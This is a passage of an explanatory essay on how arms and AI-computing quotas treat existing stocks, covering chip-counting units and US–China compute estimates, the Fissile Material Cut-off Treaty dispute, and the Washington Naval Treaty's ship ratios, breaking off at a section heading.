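# How Arms and Computing Quotas Treat Stocks Already Held

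## What a quota counts, and who holds what today

An arms quota is a limit that states accept on how much of a weapon, or the material for it, each may make or own. Governments have agreed quotas on battleships, missile launchers and enriched uranium, and in recent years researchers have proposed similar limits on the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). No international quota on computing power appears to be in force, but American rules from 2025 and 2026 govern how many advanced chips US companies may sell abroad.

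When a quota begins, the parties already own a good deal of whatever it limits. A party's existing stock is the weapons, weapon material or chips it holds on that day. Somebody has to decide what happens to this stock, and because it is all there is on the first day, the decision does much to determine who comes out of the agreement stronger.

### Two kinds of cap

An invented case keeps the arithmetic simple. State A holds 1,000 units of something, say missiles or chips, and State B holds 100.

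A production cap limits how much each party may make or acquire in a period. Suppose state A has 1,000 units, state B has 100, and the cap allows each 50 new units a year. After ten years they have 1,500 and 600. The ratio between them has fallen from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, but A is still 900 units ahead because the cap doesn't reduce the stock A already had. A stricter cap slows the fall in the ratio. At 10 new units a year, A would still have five and a half times as much as B after a decade, and a complete halt to production would hold the ratio at 10 to 1. The gap shrinks only as units leave the stocks, at a speed that depends on the retirement rate, the share of a stock that wears out or that its owner withdraws each year.

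A holdings cap limits the total a party may possess at one time, including what it already held. If the cap is 500 units for each state, A starts 500 units over the limit, while B can add 400. Negotiators can sign a production cap without discussing A's 1,000 units, but they have to address those units under a holdings cap unless they set the limit high enough to cover them.

The counting date is the date or period whose holdings negotiators use to set quotas or decide what is exempt. If two states sign in June and agree to go by what each held on the previous 1 January, missiles that one of them built in March do not increase its quota or its exemption. Each party normally submits a declaration, an official statement of what it holds and where, which inspectors then check.

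Grandfathering means letting items or rights that predate a rule continue on easier terms than new ones. For example, a city grandfathers old wood stoves if it bans them in new houses but lets people keep using the ones they have. An early mover is a party that built up a large stock before anyone agreed on limits. State A would be an early mover if it bought most of its thousand units in the five years before the talks.

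Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and using retained stock or factories for the forbidden purpose before others can respond. A state with chips in an inspected data centre could expel the inspectors and start a prohibited training run within a week.

### Tons, launchers, kilograms and H100-equivalents

Negotiators need to cap something that inspectors can count. Inspectors can't count "naval strength", so negotiators have usually settled for a rough stand-in for military power.

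The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 measured warships by standard displacement, the weight in tons of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel. A ton of new battleship counted the same as a ton of old battleship. SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, counted missile launchers, chiefly silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. Satellites could photograph a silo but not a spare missile in a shed. However, a launcher counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or several.

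Nuclear material is measured in kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Weight alone is not enough for uranium, because its usefulness for a bomb depends on how much of it is the isotope uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

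AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance of 15,824. A TFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and FP16 is a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Total Processing Performance, a measure from American export rules, multiplies the TFLOP/s by the number of bits, so 989 times 16 gives 15,824. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

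Most published estimates define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, on the grounds that the large AI companies now do much of their work in 8-bit formats. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so seven of them would just cross MIRI's threshold of 16. The choice between 8 and 16 bits makes little difference in most cases, because a chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

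Counting chips by number, as the 1972 agreement counted launchers, would help whoever owns many weak ones. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's figures, puts China's share of the world's AI chips since 2022 at 18% by number but less than 10% by computing power.

The other complication is that much of what chips now do is inference, the running of finished models, which depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast data moves in and out of it, as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI has built a separate index for inference by AI agents. Its *Data Insights* reports that in one year the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times in 8-bit computing power and 4.6 times on the inference index. A Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that on this index one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips is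 worth eight of its older H200s, a far larger gap than in peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounts for about 73% of the world's stock on the inference index and 50% on the 8-bit measure.

A party with new chips would therefore appear to have considerably more computing power under one unit than under the other. But in a test with one large Chinese model, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that the inference index predicted. H100-equivalents on the 8-bit measure remain the usual unit, and the figures below use them wherever the source specifies its unit.

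### How much computing power there is

Estimates of the world total go out of date within months. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. In May, Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put it at around 20 million. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year since then, it passed 30 million around November 2026, but this extrapolation should carry less weight than the other three figures. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

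These are totals of chips delivered. Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not subtract retired chips, and it includes chips that may not yet be installed. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia, which supplied over 60% of the total according to Stanford HAI, so the world figure is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of the smaller suppliers.

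### Who holds it

The division between countries is harder to establish. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an April 2026 commentary by Phillips-Robins and Tan in AI Frontiers, puts the United States' computing power at between 9 and 12 times China's. It measures a country's computing power as its stock of AI processors, with each processor weighted by how effective it is.

Epoch has since studied the question using customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an entry of 27 October 2026, reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. According to figures relayed by Banyan Hill, the American share of new computing power grew from 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the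 first half of 2026. These are shares of what arrived in a period rather than of what is there now, but so much of the world's stock is recent that the two can't differ much.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters by location, as of May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's computing performance and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power. That figure may cover only the computing power used to train models, since *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for a 16-fold advantage in training.

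The ratios differ mostly because estimates of China's stock differ. If the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents (72% of 20 million), a lead of 16 to 1 gives China 0.9 million, Phillips-Robins and Tan's range gives it 1.2 to 1.6 million, and Epoch's 7 to 1 gives it 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) tries to add up every chip China could have bought, made or smuggled, and arrives at about 2.8 million, three times the lowest of these estimates.

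The estimates differ partly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, which a count by location would assign to the countries where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Yet Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures. That database sorts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are located. American cloud companies fairly often build abroad, so an American total by ownership should be somewhat higher than one by location.

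A second ChinaTalk estimate, by Nick Corvino, also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino worked from demand, estimating how much computing China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance need and adding a cluster for training. This gave a minimum of about 558,000. He then multiplied by five, on the assumption that only 20% of China's chips are in use at a given moment. By his own account that share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which gives totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million respectively. The match between the two methods may therefore owe a lot to luck, and ChinaTalk concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

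For chips physically inside each country, Epoch's figure of roughly 7 to 1 is the best documented and most recent. For computing power that each side can use, ratios from about 5 to 1 up to 12 to 1, the top of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, seem defensible. The 10 to 1 ratio between States A and B is a round number chosen from within that range, not an estimate.

Real holdings also differ from the example in who owns them. State A owns its thousand units, but the American government owns very little of the American stock. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, rent nearly all of their computing power. The governments that signed the arms treaties owned their silos and battleships, but a government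 that accepted a quota on chips would be accepting it largely on behalf of private companies, some of which keep part of their hardware in third countries.

### Four treatments of existing stock

Suppose State A holds 1,000 units, State B holds 100, and they agree to a quota. They could exempt existing units and limit only new production. They could fix shares in proportion to existing holdings, so that A would receive ten units of any future allowance for each one B receives. They could set a common ceiling, which caps every party's holdings at the same number, and require A to remove its surplus, which would be 900 units if the ceiling were 100. Or they could let both states keep all their units under monitoring, with limits on how the units are used but not on how many each state holds.

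## Capping new production and leaving existing stocks alone

The simplest way to treat existing stocks is to exempt them and limit only what the parties make or acquire later. The main attempt to limit weapons this way is the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT), which would end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993. Governments still haven't agreed on a text, in large part because they disagree about whether it should also cover existing material.

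### The case for a production-only treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) already bars most countries from making fissile material for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*, a cut-off treaty would newly restrict only nine countries: the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and four countries outside it (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). No international agreement now limits how much fissile material any of the nine may produce for weapons.

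Supporters of a production-only treaty argue that inspectors could check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. A cut-off would extend that work to the nine nuclear-armed states. Existing stocks would be harder to check. In *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Podvig (2024) points out that much of the material is inside weapons, and he expects no state to let inspectors close enough to measure it. Most of the material that governments have declared surplus is also still in secret forms, such as weapon components. Inspectors would also have to work from production records that are several decades old and contain errors.

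A production-only treaty also requires little of the states with the largest stocks. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states had stopped making fissile material for weapons by 1996. France has dismantled its military production plants and the United States has shut down its own, so either could sign without giving up any of its existing stock.

Delay has a drawback too, because some states are still producing fissile material. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, puts Pakistan's weapons plutonium at 580 kilograms at the start of 2024 and India's at 700. A year later the IPFM's figures were 620 and 730. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, the two states together had added enough plutonium for about nine bombs in a year. Pakistan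 had also added some 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If a dispute over existing stocks held up the treaty for ten years, the two states would add about 700 kilograms of plutonium at that rate. These rates are rough, since the yearly changes are smaller than the margins of error.

Supporters expect separate agreements to deal with the stocks this treaty leaves out, and there is a good precedent. Under an agreement with the United States, Russia converted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into fuel for power reactors.

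The argument is weaker on the growth of arsenals, because a state with plenty of material can go on building warheads after a ban stops it from producing more. Mian and Nayyar (2010), in *Playing the Nuclear Game*, assume 5 kilograms of plutonium per simple warhead. On that assumption, Russia's 88 tonnes of weapons plutonium would be enough for 17,600 warheads, about four times the 4,400 or so that Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate are in Russia's military stockpile. France has said it will build new weapons, as necessary, from material it released when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

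China's estimated 2.9 tonnes, by contrast, would make 580 warheads at 5 kilograms each, fewer than the 620 that Kristensen and Korda estimate it already has. Chinese warheads may well use less than 5 kilograms, and the estimate of the stock could be off by a fifth. Still, a cut-off would probably constrain China sooner than the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states. It is also the only one of the five that has never formally announced a halt to production.

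A ban on production alone would also let states acquire material from each other. The NPT doesn't forbid transfers among its five nuclear-weapon states, and Podvig cites independent estimates that more than half of Britain's highly enriched uranium came from the United States. He wants the treaty to cover transfers too, but concedes that a ban on transferring material reserved for weapons would be virtually impossible to verify.

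### The ratio and the gap

In the example of States A and B, a complete halt to production holds the ratio at 10 to 1. If each may instead add 200 units a year and nothing is retired, the stocks develop as follows:

| Years after the cap begins | State A | State B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 900 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1.8 to 1 | 900 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 1.4 to 1 | 900 |
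| 20 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 1.2 to 1 | 900 |

If each party adds *g* units a year for *t* years, the ratio is (1,000 + *gt*) / (100 + *gt*). The ratio approaches 1 as *gt* grows but never reaches it.

A more equal ratio comes with a much larger total. If each state builds 200 units a year, their combined stock grows from 1,100 units to 3,100 in five years. A complete halt is the best production cap for anyone who wants fewer weapons, but it also leaves B furthest behind in proportion.

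The calculation assumes that B can use its whole allowance, but an equal allowance benefits the party with more factories more. If B's factories can make only 50 units a year while A makes its full 200, B has 350 units after five years, the ratio is 5.7 to 1, and the gap has grown to 1,650 units.

Leaving out retirement is a fair simplification for fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million, so a stock shrinks only if its owner uses it up or disposes of it. (Chips are different, and people who would exempt existing chips can argue that new ones will soon far outnumber them.) Because the cut-off treaty would set the allowance at zero and the material barely decays, the ratio between any two states' stocks of weapons material would stay at its first-day level unless one of them chose to reduce its stock.

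### The Shannon mandate of 1995

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, is supposed to negotiate the treaty. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1994 the Conference asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find out what its members would accept.

Pakistan had supported the General Assembly's resolution the year before, but it wanted the negotiating mandate to include limits on existing stocks. In March 1995 Shannon proposed a mandate to negotiate a ban on making fissile material for weapons. The treaty was to treat all its members alike and be "internationally and effectively verifiable". The mandate did not mention existing stocks, but Shannon recorded in the accompanying report that members had agreed to this wording on the understanding that any state could raise other issues during the negotiations, including past production.

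Both sides could accept this. A state that wanted only a production ban had a mandate for one, and Pakistan had a written assurance that it could bring up the issue of existing stocks. But Shannon had postponed the disagreement until the negotiations, which gave each side a reason to worry about starting them.

The Western nuclear powers have supported a ban only on future production. In 2006 the United States proposed a fifteen-year ban without verification, which undercut one of the better arguments for a production-only treaty. President Obama reversed the position on verification in 2009. France submitted its own draft of a production ban in 2015. Podvig suggests that some nuclear-armed states prefer such a ban because they believe their existing stocks will cover all conceivable future needs.

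### "Freeze inequality"

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The UN Security Council told them to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and both ignored it. Under American pressure, Pakistan agreed to negotiate on the basis of the Shannon mandate, but it said it would seek a solution to unequal stockpiles. Its ambassador to the Conference, Munir Akram, argued that India would turn its large stocks of fissile material into weapons, and that Pakistan could not "agree to freeze inequality". He objected even to the word "cut-off", because it implied a halt only to future production. He proposed "fissile material treaty" instead, and several governments still use that name. A committee set up in late 1998 made little progress, and the Conference failed to revive it the next year.

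In 2006 Masood Khan, by then Pakistan's ambassador, called for a mandatory programme to eliminate differences between states' stocks. States would move material from their military stocks to civilian use on a fixed schedule and place it under safeguards, which are inspections to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The states with the largest stocks, worldwide and within each region, would go first, until the "unsafeguarded stocks are equalized at the lowest level possible". If State B made this demand of State A, A would have to put 900 of its 1,000 units under safeguards before B gave up anything.

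In May 2009 the Conference, with Pakistan's assent, adopted a programme of work that included negotiations on the treaty. Pakistan then delayed the start with procedural demands. In February 2010 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, explained that Pakistan had hoped the new Obama administration would address its concerns and no longer believed it would.

Mian and Nayyar doubt that stockpiles were the whole reason. In October 1998 Pakistan's foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, said nuclear scientists had advised that the country already had enough enriched material to sign the treaty without harm. The main change since then was the nuclear agreement between the United States and India, signed into law in 2008, which let India import uranium for its power reactors and so freed more of its own uranium for weapons. Former Pakistani officials suggested Pakistan should get a similar deal in exchange for talks.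 Pakistan's generals also worried about India's missile defences and its much larger conventional forces, and managers in the nuclear complex wanted a return on the production plants they had just expanded.

Other states may have been glad to let Pakistan take the blame. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Clinton in 1999, "We will never sign the treaty." China didn't endorse the plan of work proposed in March 2010 either.

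### The talks in 2026

The treaty has still had supporters since then. In 2024 twelve countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, launched a group called FMCT Friends to press for immediate negotiations. Eighteen states and the European Union submitted a United Nations working paper, *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, ahead of the 2026 conference to review the NPT.

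Some states without nuclear weapons share Pakistan's wish for more than a production ban. Egypt's delegate told a United Nations committee in 2025 that Egypt wanted "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty". In 2014, South Africa expressed doubts about a simple cut-off, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*. Podvig explains that such states worry they would have no leverage left over disarmament once the nuclear powers had their production ban. Their precedent is the NPT, which commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament but gives other states few ways to hold them to it.

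The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreement, as the two before it had (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). In August Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament for the rest of the year's session (Arab News, *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization*, 2026). The post puts Pakistan in charge of the annual report, though it could already block negotiations as an ordinary member. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* listed the treaty among the "long-standing" issues that the Conference would take up. There is no sign that negotiations on a text have begun.

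### How unequal the stocks are

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium, but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium, is in weapons or available for them. The IPFM's estimates by country, which appear in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, are in tonnes:

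| Country | Uranium for weapons | Plutonium for weapons | Other separated plutonium | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 (± 120) | 88 (± 8) | 106 | Stopped |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 49 | Stopped |
| France | 25 (± 6) | 6 (± 1) | 99 | Stopped |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | 117 | Stopped |
| China | 14 (± 3) | 2.9 (± 0.6) | 0.04 (in 2016) | Stopped |
| Pakistan | 5.5 (± 1.6) | 0.62 (± 0.21) | none | Continuing |
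| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 (± 0.1) | none | Plutonium, probably |
| India | none | 0.73 (± 0.17) | 11 (± 6) | Plutonium |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 | none | Plutonium; uranium uncertain |
| Japan | none | none | 44 | None |

Russia and the United States hold about 94% of the world's weapons uranium and 90% of its weapons plutonium. A treaty that exempted existing stocks would leave these shares almost unchanged.

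The boundary between weapons plutonium and other plutonium depends partly on promises, and some of those have lapsed. Under an agreement updated in 2010, Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States ended its disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the surplus to industry. Russia's "other" plutonium includes 25 tonnes from weapons, which is 40 times Pakistan's entire stock of weapons plutonium. Russia had pledged not to put this plutonium to military use, but a Russian law of October 2025 may have cancelled the pledge.

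Pakistan's complaint, however, is mainly about India, which has less material meant for weapons than Pakistan does. By the IAEA's measure, Pakistan's uranium and plutonium together are enough for about 275 bombs (taking the uranium as 90% uranium-235), compared with about 90 for India. The two countries have similar numbers of warheads, with 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan according to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026).

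The disparity appears only if one adds India's 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from the used fuel of power reactors. India has neither placed this material under safeguards nor promised to keep it out of weapons. Counting it brings India to nearly 1,500 bombs' worth, about five times Pakistan's total. Given the uncertainty about the 11 tonnes alone, the true multiple could be anywhere from under three to eight. (Both counts leave out about 6 tonnes of Indian uranium, enriched to only 30–45%, that India is believed to be making for submarine reactors.)

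The IPFM considers India's reactor-grade plutonium usable in weapons, even in a simple design, but classifies it as "not directly available" because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, which produce new plutonium as they run. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use it directly in weapons, but Mian and Nayyar cite reports that India used plutonium below weapons grade in at least one of its 1998 tests. Pakistan's fear therefore has some basis, but it concerns what India might do with this material rather than the weapons stock India has.

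The long deadlock has not obviously hurt Pakistan. Mian and Nayyar estimated that in 2009 it had about 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 100 kilograms of weapons plutonium, and judged its holdings roughly similar to India's. The current estimates are 5.5 tonnes and 620 kilograms. Part of this rise must come from revised estimates, since Mian and Nayyar expected only about 2.5 tonnes of uranium by 2020. At the latest rates, Pakistan adds enough material for around 12 bombs a year and India enough for about 4.

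Despite this apparent reason to keep refusing, a production ban might benefit Pakistan because it would stop India from using its larger unused capacity. Mian and Nayyar calculated that India's first breeder reactor could make 90 to 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, and its power reactors up to 200 kilograms, if India solved some practical problems. Preventing that expansion is perhaps the best argument for a ban from Pakistan's own point of view.

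### What a compromise could give Pakistan

Podvig examined several ways to deal with existing stocks, some of which would work even if the treaty covered only production. Any such treaty needs inspectors and procedures to make sure new material for civilian reactors or submarines doesn't end up in weapons. Governments could place existing material under the same system.

One option is to let each state decide how much of its stock is surplus and give up that amount. This has worked before. Besides Russia's 500 tonnes, the United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and Britain put about 5 tonnes of military plutonium under civilian safeguards. No state has to reveal its total. But Pakistan could count on India to give up only what India chose to call surplus, which might be nothing. Podvig doubts that a treaty could impose a binding definition of surplus,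 because any state could cite its security needs to justify keeping a stock of almost any size.

States could also use the system for what Podvig calls disarmament material, the uranium and plutonium freed when states cut warheads under a separate agreement. If the FMCT had existed in time, Russia and the United States could each have sent their 34 tonnes through it instead of negotiating a special arrangement. Pakistan would gain from this only after India had agreed to cut its warheads. Even then, the reactor-grade plutonium would stay where it is, since it isn't in any warhead.

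Mandatory declarations of existing stocks would do more. They would give Pakistan an official Indian figure in place of an estimate with a margin of 6 tonnes either way, and give later negotiators a baseline for reductions. Inspectors couldn't open warheads, but UNIDIR has proposed "deferred verification", in which a state declares its sensitive stock separately and inspectors do not need access to the material in weapons at the outset. Pakistan would have to make a declaration too, and might be reluctant to publish figures showing that it had more weapons material than India.

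The option closest to Pakistan's 2006 proposal is to require states to eliminate part of their stocks. Deciding how much each state may keep would require assumptions about how many warheads it needs, how much material is in each and how large a reserve it should have. Podvig finds it "difficult to imagine an acceptable mechanism" for this. Equalisation could also disadvantage Pakistan, which would have to give up about two-thirds of its stock to match India's if only material for weapons were counted.

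Podvig's much narrower suggestion for South Asia is that India accept a transparency arrangement showing that its reactor-grade plutonium did not go into weapons. India could still burn that plutonium in its breeder reactors. The ban would already cover any weapons-grade plutonium those reactors produced after the treaty took effect, because it would be new production. On the IPFM's figures, the arrangement would remove the entire disparity that Pakistan complains of without India giving up any material. It would not affect India's conventional forces or missile defences, so Pakistan might still refuse.

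India would also have to agree, and neither India nor Pakistan has shown much interest in transparency. In December 2023, both were among the five states that voted against a General Assembly paragraph asking states that make or hold fissile material for weapons to adopt transparency measures among themselves.

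## Fixing shares in proportion to existing holdings

Negotiators can set each party's limit in proportion to its existing stock instead of exempting that stock. Suppose State A, with 1,000 units, and State B, with 100, agree to halve their stocks. A keeps 500 units and B keeps 50. The gap falls from 900 to 450, but A still has ten times as much as B. By contrast, a production cap with equal allowances narrows the ratio but leaves the gap unchanged.

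Whether B gains from the cut depends on what it wants its weapons for. If B mainly fears an attack by A, it is better off facing 500 missiles than 1,000. But if B needs at least 80 missiles to deter some third state, falling to 50 may hurt it more than losing 500 hurts A.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 reduced fleets and set each country's share largely by its existing strength. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side had built or begun.

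### The case for using existing strength

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, made the case for proportional shares when he opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. His speech appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). The United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive programmes to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. Hughes argued that no navy would stop building alone and that any fair agreement had to start from existing strength because "one nation is as free to compete as another".

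A state that dislikes its share can refuse to sign and go on building. The states most likely to win an arms race must therefore find an agreement at least as attractive as the race. In 1921 the likely winner was probably the United States, which had 15 unfinished capital ships totalling 618,000 tons. Japan had seven, totalling about 289,000 tons, and had not yet laid down two of them. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* credits Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, with seeing that limits could work in Japan's favour, because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too.

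Existing strength is also easier to agree on than national need. In November 1921 Katō reportedly said that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60% of the tonnage of the larger navies, and perhaps near-equality in purely defensive vessels. Hughes replied in a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*) that to raise the ratio "on general assumptions of national needs is simply to go back to competitive building". Britain could have answered Katō by pointing to its empire, and the United States to its two coasts.

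Fixing shares in proportion to existing holdings works less well when those holdings reflect unusual circumstances. Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening proposal because the First World War had distorted the size of their navies, so negotiators had to settle those two shares separately.

### Unfinished ships and the ratio

Hughes proposed a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. He told his ambassador that existing strength, "including the extent of construction of ships in process", would put Japan nearer to 50% than 60% of the American total, and that he had rounded up to be generous.

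But the result depended heavily on the unfinished ships. Japan's finished capital ships came to a little over 60% of America's by tonnage, or about two-thirds with the new battleship Mutsu, based on the figures in the American proposal and the final treaty. If every unfinished ship counts as complete, the ratio drops to about 55%. Hughes's method gave credit for work already done, which favoured the United States because some of its new ships were 60 to 80% complete.

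The choice of which ships to count mattered even more between the United States and Britain. Britain had about a million tons of finished capital ships, including some already scrapped, against 728,000 tons for the United States. Adding the ships each had under construction or planned would have put the United States slightly ahead. Hughes proposed equality and offered to scrap all 15 of the American ships that helped to justify it, so most of them never went to sea. The United States had already spent over $330 million on the 15 ships.

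The example of States A and B shows how far such a rule can shift a ratio. Suppose B has another 100 units under construction, each half finished. If only finished units count, A leads by 10 to 1. The lead falls to 6.7 to 1 if each unfinished unit counts as half a unit, and to 5 to 1 if each counts as a whole one. Negotiators of a proportional chip quota would face the same choice over chips that companies had ordered but not yet installed.

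### What the Washington treaty required

The UK Foreign Office's official text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists by name the 70 capital ships that the five countries could keep at first. Separate tables list the ships they had to scrap.

| Country | Ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Named ships to scrap at once | Eventual ceiling in tons |
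|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 28 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 20 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 16 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | none | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | none | 175,000 |

Thirteen of the American ships to be scrapped and six of the Japanese ones were unfinished. Britain also gave up four ships that were under construction or planned, and Japan gave up eight that it had planned but not laid down.

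Owners had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition, fire-control equipment and either their side armour or their engines. They then had another year to sink the ships or break them up. Each navy could keep one capital ship as a target, and the three largest navies could each keep two old ones for non-combatant use.

Only the ceilings matched the 5 to 5 to 3 ratio exactly, and the fleets were to reach them as replacements entered service. A country could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and lay down the successor after 17. With a few exceptions, nobody could lay down a new capital ship until ten years after Hughes's speech. New ships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 16 inches. Under the replacement tables, which run to 1942, the United States and Britain would each end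 up with 15 new or recent ships and Japan with nine.

The parties also had to stop navies from rebuilding old ships so heavily that they were effectively new. The three largest navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but they could not thicken the side armour or change the main guns, with one exception for Britain. France and Italy had more freedom because their ships were weaker.

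France still had reasons to object, because it started with considerably more tonnage than Italy but received the same ceiling, about 40,000 tons below what it held. When it ratified the treaty in 1923, the French government declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the parties' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

The treaty addressed Japan's geographic position separately from the ratio. The United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and Japan accepted a similar restriction on several of its own islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would have poor repair facilities nearby, so Japan's 60% ratio understated its strength in its own waters. In *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American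 History, April 1922), one critic called the quarrel over 10 to 6 or 10 to 7 "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

### Turning battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

Aircraft carriers had separate ceilings of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Existing carriers counted as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any age. A new carrier could normally displace up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could make them from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap.

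This exception saved governments money by letting them convert ships they had already partly paid for. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and the battleship Kaga. Two 33,000-ton carriers would use almost half of the American carrier allowance and four-fifths of the Japanese one.

The treaty thus let the navies keep these hulls without counting them as capital ships. In 1922 nobody knew how valuable carriers would be. By 1941, when Akagi and Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, it was clear the exception had preserved some very valuable ships.

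### The dispute over Mutsu

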